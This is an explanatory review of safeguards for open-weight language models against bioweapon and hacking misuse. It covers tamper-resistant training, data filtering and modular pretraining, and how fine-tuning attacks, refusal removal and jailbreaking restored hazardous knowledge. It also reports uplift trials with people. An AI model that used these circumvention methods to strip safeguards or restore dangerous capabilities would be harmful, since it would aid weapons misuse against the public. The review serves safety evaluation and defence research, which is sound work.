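A developer who wants to publish a model's weights without helping someone build a biological weapon needs a safeguard that is harder to undo than refusals. Researchers have tried two strategies. Tamper-resistant training prepares a finished model so that harmful fine-tuning fails or becomes expensive. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to draw on if its refusals are removed. Both strategies aim to make a dangerous capability too expensive to restore. Neither can make restoring it impossible, since anyone with enough data and computing power could train a new model from scratch.

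### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed TAR, the best-known form of tamper-resistant training, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and scrambled its internal representation of a hazardous subject, such as weapons-related biology, until the model answered questions on the subject little better than chance. This is a form of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model already has. Fine-tuning normally brings the knowledge back within a few hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of text.

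TAR therefore includes the attack in the training. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much the copy has recovered. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. If θ stands for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after an attack a, the training minimises

4 × (average of T(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + G(θ)

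where T is high if the attacked copy has recovered hazardous knowledge and G is high if the original has lost useful ability. The 4 is the weight the team gave to resistance in the biology version.

The results depended heavily on how the team defined T. When the team rewarded large errors on hazardous text, the attacker's errors rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again. When it instead rewarded uncertainty, the attacked copy spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words, and this eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

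The team tested the result on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but are not dangerous themselves. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. The team ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks in biology, most of them 500 steps long.

| Biology version of Llama 3 | General knowledge | Hazardous subject, before attack | Hazardous subject, after attack (average) |
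|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR did similarly well in chemistry and hacking, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points over the three subjects. A version meant to protect refusals worked much less well. After fine-tuning, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama 3.

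Averaging over 26 attacks also overstates the strength of the defence, because a real attacker will use whichever attack works. If 25 attacks left the score at 34 per cent and one restored it to 65, the average would be only 35.2. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against low-rank adaptation, the cheap form of fine-tuning described above.

### How small changes defeated the defence

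Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested TAR with a new team. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score.

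A defence that usually works does little to stop someone who can keep trying in private. If an attack succeeds one time in five, five attempts have a 67 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^5), and ten have an 89 per cent chance.

Starting the fine-tuning more gently made the attack succeed consistently. The team found that TAR caused enormous adjustments in the first few steps, which probably wrecked the attacker's copy. So the defence seems to have worked largely by making training unstable, while the knowledge remained. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text also largely recovered the knowledge. With the first published version of TAR, putting the questions in Llama's usual chat format raised the score from 25 to over 45 per cent without any fine-tuning. The developers' second version fixed this, but it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

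The damage to general ability was also worse than it first appeared. The second version scored 55.0 per cent on MMLU, down from 65.7, but only 4.8 per cent on a test of school mathematics, down from 74.4. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU had not shown how badly the model wrote. Few developers would publish a model that damaged, however well it resisted tampering.

Qi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in RepNoise, another defence of the period. They suggest that developers describe a defence the way manufacturers certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover an expert with an hour or better tools.

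### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly confirmed these doubts. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples, while outside testers have found that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps. Testing against fine-tuning alone isn't enough either. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past TAR and a similar defence without any fine-tuning, because the knowledge was still in the weights.

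In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (November 2026) tested whether a developer could remove one skill from a finished model, keep it removed under attack and leave related skills intact. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous skills, and no method they tried did all three.

In one experiment, the pair tried to remove an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's ability to program in Perl without damaging its ability in Python or Bash. When they edited all 36 layers at once, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent within six training steps, too suddenly to stop at a chosen point. In other runs of this kind, the model got worse at Bash before it had lost enough of its Perl ability. Editing a single layer avoided the damage in all five attempts, but fine-tuning on only eight examples then restored at least half of the lost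 Perl ability.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to refuse questions about geography, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. It refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" They then had a weaker model suggest several cities and asked the trained model about each one, yes or no. When the right city was among the suggestions, the trained model picked it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the unaltered model. This showed that most of the facts had survived the training, though the method would not have helped an attacker here, because the weaker model's top guess was about as accurate overall.

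A developer can overestimate how much a model has unlearned by testing the version in training instead of the saved copy. Published weights usually have fewer digits than the weights used in training, so rounding can erase a change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight. With two gentle unlearning methods, the version in training had lost between 2.3 and 7.2 times as much of its knowledge of Perl as the saved copy, judged by the probability each gave to correct programs. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training cannot by itself justify an open release today.

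### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering has done better. For *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), a project of the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch on text from which they had removed much of the biology relevant to weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the small pieces into which models split text.

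The filter had two stages, to limit the computation needed to process hundreds of millions of documents. The first searched for terms on a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 relevant papers. About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then assessed the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the first stage had flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total, including many harmless ones.

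The filtered models scored at chance on the harder form of the biology test, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. The team saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. The models still did poorly on the hazardous questions after the team fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. By contrast, circuit breaking, a leading defence added after training, failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text.

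The filtered models probably resisted tampering because fine-tuning had to teach them the subject from scratch. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training used, so a determined attacker could fine-tune on much more.

Filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tested.

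How much this matters depends on whether the user or the model finds the paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right document could read it without the model's help. But a model may explain the document or combine it with ten others. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, however, so a model without knowledge of virology may be bad at finding the information it lacks. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

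The experiment also used small models that were weak for their size, and it measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, not laboratory work. Casper and colleagues cite the OpenAI study of gpt-oss described earlier, in which one version of filtering was ineffective. Training the filtered models on false biology, an attempt to go further, often raised their scores on the hazardous questions instead of lowering them.

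### How to measure resistance

The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200. Data may be a greater obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used texts from the makers of WMDP, who spent over $200,000 on their texts and questions.

| Measure | The *Deep Ignorance* attack | What it leaves out |
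|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | How much text each step uses |
| Text | 305 million tokens | How relevant the text is |
| Computing | 34 chip-hours, about $200 | Failed attempts, and the skill to run them |
| Data | Over $200,000 to create the texts and test | That others pay nothing once somebody shares the data |

Anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand, so the number of steps a model resists is a poor guide to who could attack it. The need for training data excludes more people, and those who can write good material on pathogens least need a model's help. But a well-funded group could hire such experts and then publish the data or the restored model.

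Nobody knows how these costs grow with model size. Each training step takes more compute on a larger model, but a larger model may also need fewer steps to learn the same material. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that its author knew of no rigorous study of the question.

A test run only at the end of fine-tuning would rate two models equal if both scored 60 per cent on hazardous questions after 1,000 steps, even if one reached that score after 10 steps and the other after 900. *TamperTest* therefore measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single figure, a "tamper resistance integral".

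Proud and Fram use a worst-case standard instead. They fix a budget for the attacker and require the hazardous score to stay below a limit for every attack within that budget and every form of questioning. The loss of useful ability must stay below a second limit. This standard matches how an attacker would behave, but testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so a pass is always provisional.

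### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses comes from a small share of documents, and most users never need it. To exploit a software flaw, however, a model must read code, work out what a program does and think of inputs its author didn't expect, and it needs the same skills to repair software. GLM-5.3, for example, improved at both programming and hacking in the same post-training. A filter that removes only texts about attacks leaves the shared skills in place, while one that removes enough programming to prevent hacking ruins the model for its most common professional use.

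Casper and colleagues therefore regard filtering training data as promising for whole fields of science, but leave open whether it can limit hacking without harming defence. They also report poor results for very narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. A model doesn't need rare facts to be insulting, so it can still produce insults after they are removed from its training text.

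Some researchers are trying to isolate dangerous knowledge inside the model instead of discarding it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to every layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. The virology modules learn from every virology paper in the training data, while the rest of the network learns from only some of them. Deleting those modules after training removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. With modules for four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. A developer could publish the version without any of the modules and let vetted scientists use one with the virology modules on its own servers.

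The team measures how much a model still knows about a subject as a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training. In a small trial on children's stories, one deleted topic had a ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen those stories and 0.99 for a topic that the team kept. The first two ratios are well above zero because other stories teach much of the same language.

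In a larger model, the method removed knowledge of virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and a rare programming language about as well as filtering did, and was about as good at preventing fine-tuning from restoring it. But this fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. The gap between models with and without knowledge of a subject widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models.

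The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the module learned from research papers on security while ordinary code stayed in the main training data. The team also measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could break into systems. Anthropic supported the research. Its account of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says that none of the company's production models use the method. It adds that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

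*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The method adds new experts to a trained model and moves hazardous knowledge into them, so that a developer can remove those experts before release. The paper reports that further training could then improve general ability without restoring much of the hazardous ability.

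Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, is also studying whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general ones. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company asks whether better-chosen training data or later training can reduce dangerous capabilities "that depend on specialized knowledge", a description that fits biology much better than hacking. It calls this an active research question, not an established solution.

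Several of the open problems that Casper and colleagues list would arise even in biology. A filter built for English may miss dangerous facts in another language or in a diagram. A large model may also work out such facts from harmless ones, and nobody can yet predict when. Developers may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a training run, and may then have to train the model again.

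### Publishing a model that lacks a capability

If weights can be made to lack a capability, publishing them need not spread it. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, argues that even a model with all its safeguards removed is unlikely to help with a subject of which it is "deeply ignorant". A developer could then publish a model that is strong at mathematics and programming but weak at virology, with little danger from its biology. This supports the capability thesis, because two equally irreversible releases would carry very different risks depending on what the weights contain. It also means that developers have some choice about how capable a model is in each dangerous field.

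Filtering can be useful without removing a whole science. Tse and colleagues advise paying particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, those without which a given harm cannot happen. They would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning, so a developer would have to show that such a group could not train the missing capability into the model. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest to showing this, but only for small models, a modest amount of fine-tuning, and questions asked without the relevant papers supplied.

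A filtered model would also have to resist any new ways people find to restore the capability after its release. Filtering it would protect the public very little if an unfiltered model of similar strength were already available.

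## Biological weapons: tests before release and trials with people

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, described a hackathon about the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have reconstructed in the laboratory. Participants were asked to find out how to obtain and release the virus by typing openly malicious requests into two copies of Llama 2, the ordinary version with 70 billion parameters and a "Spicy" version that the team had tuned to stop refusing. The team concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

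Nobody in the hackathon attempted the task with web search alone, so comparing two versions of one model can show the effect of its refusals but not what the model adds to a web search.

### The dispute over control groups

In *Propaganda or Science*, a writer using the name 1a3orn took this criticism further by examining every source on biological risk cited in the policy paper by Seger and colleagues discussed above. According to 1a3orn, none gave good evidence for restricting open models. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest depended on a single experiment with no control group of comparable people doing the same task without a model.

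In the *Propaganda or Science* discussion, several critics of open release agreed that nobody had shown existing models to be dangerous, but objected that Seger and colleagues had never claimed this and were worried about later models. 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to the difference between existing and later models, but answered that the paper made predictions about the distant future and policy proposals for the present. One of the hackathon's organisers accepted that a group using only web search would have made the study much more rigorous, but stood by the warning about future models.

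A control group could have shown whether Llama 2 helped people in 2023, but not whether a model released in 2026 would. Predicting that requires evidence about how fast models are improving and whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people from making biological weapons. One commenter asked for this evidence, suspecting that the laboratory work was the harder part.

Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. A commenter who worked at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, pointed out that researchers in this field often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret evidence should make the rest of its reasoning unusually easy to check.

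The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then ran a study with the missing comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Experts then rated how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale.

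Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without one, according to a summary of RAND's figures by AI CERTs, a trade site. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance 64 per cent of the time if the models had no effect. Plans scored slightly higher with one of the two models and slightly lower with the other. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change" the risk of an attack.

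That is weaker than saying the models had no effect. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* points out that the results are sensitive to who is in each team, a limitation RAND itself acknowledged. The highest-scoring team concentrated on jailbreaking the models, so one skilled group may have mattered more than access to a model. The models also had their safeguards on, and people can remove safeguards from open-weight models.

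### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals, as described earlier. They also trained the larger version to be as good as possible at biology relevant to weapons, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This is worst-case fine-tuning, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. The model had a web browser and learned to alternate between reasoning and searching. Its practice questions came from public collections, from OpenAI's own collections, and from laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted mistakes. The team created the protocol questions because early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most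 at finding such mistakes. They note that assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

OpenAI then gave the model four tests of its own, covering practical knowledge that rarely gets written down, mistakes in protocols, long answers about biological threats, and troubleshooting. For the troubleshooting test, experts with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. SecureBio ran four more tests. The comparison models were a version of o3 that never refused and three leading open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking), though SecureBio finished its analysis before the last two came out.

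| Compared with | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, on OpenAI's tests | One point better on practical knowledge, worse on the other three |
| o3, on SecureBio's tests | About equal on average |
| Open-weight models, on OpenAI's tests | Clearly better at troubleshooting, about equal or slightly better elsewhere |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, on SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
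| Human experts | Still worse at finding mistakes in protocols |

The comparison with other open models was uneven, because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 60 on a test and an unaltered rival scored 57, the release would seem to add 3 points. But if the same training would have raised the rival to 62, misusers could already have made a better model, and the release would add nothing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the other models could do, so their results probably overstate how much gpt-oss added.

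They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. A group with better data might have got further. Using more computing power on each question seems not to have been enough, since taking the most common answer from many copies of the model brought no improvement.

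The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, for two reasons. On most tests, at least one existing open model performed about as well as gpt-oss, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. And even after the training, gpt-oss was no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they already have in creating known biological threats.

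This definition concerns what people can do with a model, but the evidence consisted of a model's answers to questions. OpenAI had no trial showing what score corresponds to meaningful help for a novice. The margin was also fairly narrow, because less than three weeks earlier the company had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the same level if progress continued, and warned developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

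Tse and colleagues now call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release. They also want developers to test other changes, such as merging two models or editing the weights directly.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines followed OpenAI's example with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it published in July 2026. The company says it ran its own tests of the model's knowledge of weapons and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also gave four outside organisations early access, one of which, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of the model to stop refusing requests and tested those.

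Thinking Machines concluded in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) that Inkling offered no material uplift "beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful knowledge easier to use. Test scores miss this effect, which is possible even if a model contains no more harmful knowledge than its rivals.

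Neither document gives scores for the biological tests, so outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust. 1a3orn made a similar complaint about Anthropic's statements in 2023. Reflection AI, a competitor, has since provided a partial check. In November 2026 it tested Inkling and other open models on 107 questions about practical virology. Inkling answered 55.5 per cent correctly and GLM-5.2 answered 56.4 per cent. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month when Inkling came out, so these scores are consistent with the claim that Inkling added little. The scores don't cover the versions without refusals.

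### Beam

Reflection AI published those figures in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers its own first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam. The report compares Beam with twelve other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss. The table shows the results on four tests developed by SecureBio.

| Subject of the test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 models | Reference score for human experts |
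|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| Difficult research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| Practical virology | 52.0% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61.0% | 1st | 31% |

Beam came first on the subject closest to weapons, but five models scored within one point of each other on that subject, and all thirteen scored well above the human reference. If a score like this were enough to make a novice dangerous, earlier models would already have created that danger. Beam came eleventh on two longer tasks, in which models used software tools to work with DNA sequences.

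One of those tasks measured whether a model could get sequences past the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Beam scored 27.9 per cent on average, or 51.6 per cent when only the best of three attempts at each sequence counted. The second figure matters more for open weights, because someone with a private copy can try as often as they like. No one ordered any DNA, and a panel of language models judged the results, so even a high score would not show that the method works against a real supplier.

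Beam also refused 64.6 per cent of high-risk biological requests, more than any of the other models except Meta's Muse Glimmer, while answering 97.2 per cent of harmless ones. That is useful for a company building a product on Beam, but it is little protection against deliberate misuse. Reflection's account of its biological tests does not describe any worst-case fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues consider necessary.

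Reflection went further than OpenAI in one respect, by running a small trial with people. An outside company recruited 20 participants with no background in science or engineering and no education beyond an undergraduate degree. Ten used a version of Beam from shortly before its launch, and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no help except the model. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

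An expert marked the plans with a rubric that specialists had designed. It listed 14 things that a workable plan should contain, each marked pass or fail and weighted by importance. These made up 80 per cent of the score, and the other 20 per cent depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in order. The designers left several key items out of the rubric so that attackers could not use it as a guide.

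The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But one Kimi user's plan scored 56, and the other nine Kimi users averaged about 1.1. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. If the choice of model made no difference, at least two of the three people who scored above zero would still be Kimi users half the time.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance, covered only one pathogen and could not measure laboratory skill, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group using only the internet, so nobody can tell whether the participant who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine. The hackathon three years earlier also lacked such a group.

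Ten people are also too few to rule out a rare but serious effect. If a model could enable one novice in ten to produce a good plan, 35 per cent of groups of ten would include no such novice (0.9^10). Help that works for one person in ten would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill millions.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is better suited to the narrower question of whether Beam gives misusers more help than they could already get from a model they can download. It seems not to, though this may be partly because Beam refused far more of the high-risk requests than Kimi K3, which refused at most 35.9 per cent. A trial of versions with the refusals removed would have shown whether Beam was less capable of helping or only refused more often.

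### Novices at a computer

In contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared people using models with people using only the internet. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, switched between working with and without models from one task to the next. Comparing each person's results with and without models reduces the influence of individual talent. The other 47 could program and usually did a single coding task, either with models or without.

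Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Experts without AI had also been scored on four of the problem sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison partly reflects the novices' extra time.

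The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers. A trial with novices can therefore underestimate how much the same model would help someone better at using it.

About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to weapons, even though most of the models were closed and had safeguards. Publishing the same models' weights would therefore have made little difference to these novices, though it would make more difference where a closed service has stricter safeguards.

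The small number of participants is a weakness, since the same ten people answered most of the written questions. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found some of the questions online, so the researchers ended one set early. The main limitation is that every task took place on a screen.

### Novices in a laboratory

In two trials, participants did laboratory work. The smaller was a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet.

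*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, a randomised one run by the research organisation Active Site. The trial gave 153 people eight weeks in a working laboratory. Their tasks resembled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a pandemic pathogen. A participant had to complete the three core tasks to count as a success.

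| Trial | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, first attempt | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | Yes: a gap this large in favour of AI would occur about 26% of the time |
| Active Site, three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Yes: the true ratio of success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues say their study was too small to test for an effect. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the two groups more alike. The totals after a second attempt are unreliable because the paper reports three successes in the internet group, but the successes it describes add up to two. The study's observations are more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The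 o1 model didn't do this, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

The Active Site trial is much stronger evidence. Hong and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups should have differed only in access to models. They chose their main measure of success in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of mid-2025, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The only laboratory training they received was in safety.

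The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group, rather than 76 or 77, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a fivefold one is very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they chose beforehand.

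The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who completes a late step has normally completed the earlier ones, so a small early lead carries over into later steps.

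### Why help on paper disappears at the bench

The two largest trials ran at about the same time with similar models, but one found a fourfold benefit and the other almost none. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a senior author of the Active Site trial, explains what prompted that trial. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

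Part of the explanation is that someone with a few hours and a hard question gains a lot from a model that can answer it, while someone with eight weeks can find most of the same information in other ways. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video shows what a technique looks like, which is hard to learn from text.

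Suppose that within an afternoon 20 per cent of people using the internet find the right instructions, and 80 per cent of people using AI do. AI quadruples the success rate at this step. After eight weeks the figures might be 90 and 99 per cent. If only 7 per cent of those who have the right instructions can carry them out, the final success rates are 6.3 and 6.9 per cent. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 20,000 people in each group. This invented example shows how the same model can look transformative in one trial and useless in the other, even though both results are correct.

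The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't catch. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the details wrong on a task that required analysing DNA sequences and choosing materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

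Using AI more did not predict success in growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test for a link. So participants probably didn't fail because they neglected the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and most uploaded photographs for the models to examine. Nobody knows how much better they would have done with a year's practice at asking the models for help, or with models that made fewer mistakes.

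The laboratory trial is the best available guide to whether a beginner could do the physical work, and the computer trial is the best guide to whether a beginner could get the right information. Neither can replace the other. A written plan or a test score is weak evidence of whether someone can keep cells alive. But a laboratory trial with a 6 per cent success rate would miss help that mattered only to a talented few, who are the people most likely to succeed in an attack.

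### What this means for today's open weights

None of the trials that compared AI with the internet alone was designed to test open-weight models. The Active Site trial comes closest, because its models had no safety classifiers, much as a downloaded model has no external filter. But its models are now more than a year old. Open models have trailed closed ones by well under a year, so the best open models of late 2026 are probably better at biology than any the participants used. The small benefit measured in 2025 therefore probably underestimates the benefit of today's open models. The only recent open models in a trial with people were Beam and Kimi K3, and that trial had no laboratory work and no internet-only group for comparison. Reflection says it has begun working on laboratory trials for more capable models.

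Even a large benefit in the laboratory would not lead to an equally large increase in disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters put the chance of an outbreak caused by people at twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. These are judgements, but it is reasonable to expect the risk of an outbreak to rise less than novices' success. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught, and accidents in professional laboratories can cause outbreaks without any novice being involved.

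Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the Active Site trial, argues that help to experts matters more and will come sooner. Someone with laboratory skills lacks only some of the knowledge, and knowledge is what models provide best. Such people are far rarer than novices, and most don't want to hurt anyone. But a model that turned one capable biologist into a competent virologist could be more dangerous than one that helped a thousand beginners grow cells.

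James Zhang studied how developers describe the attackers they worry about and found that these descriptions are often missing or inconsistent. The tests described here assume different attackers. OpenAI imagined a skilled team with perhaps millions of dollars, while Reflection recruited people without a scientific education and gave them five hours. A developer could pass either test and fail the other. With open weights, a skilled team can also give its improved model to beginners. A trial that gave novices a model after worst-case fine-tuning, and compared them with novices using only the internet, would come closer to the danger that critics of open release have in mind.

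## Cyberattacks: what the best open-weight models can do in tests

Hacking is easier to test than biology, because a model can do the whole job on a computer and a tester can check whether the attack worked. In 2026, government institutes, a security firm, a research group and one of Z.ai's competitors tested open-weight models this way. Most of them tested GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August. The testers measured different parts of an attack, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

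### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and completing an attack

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets somebody make it misbehave. Finding one is only the first step in an attack, since many flaws do no more than crash the program. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to an attacker's advantage. The most serious kind achieves arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the target run any code they like. Even with such an exploit, the attacker still has to deliver it, get from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable, and avoid detection.

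| Stage | Test | What the model starts with | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw | CyberGym | Information about the flaw | Trigger it |
| Building an exploit | ExploitBench | A faulty version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and the repair for it | Gain as much control as possible, up to arbitrary code execution |
| Completing an attack | The Last Ones | Access to one point in a simulated company network | Work through 32 steps across about 20 machines |

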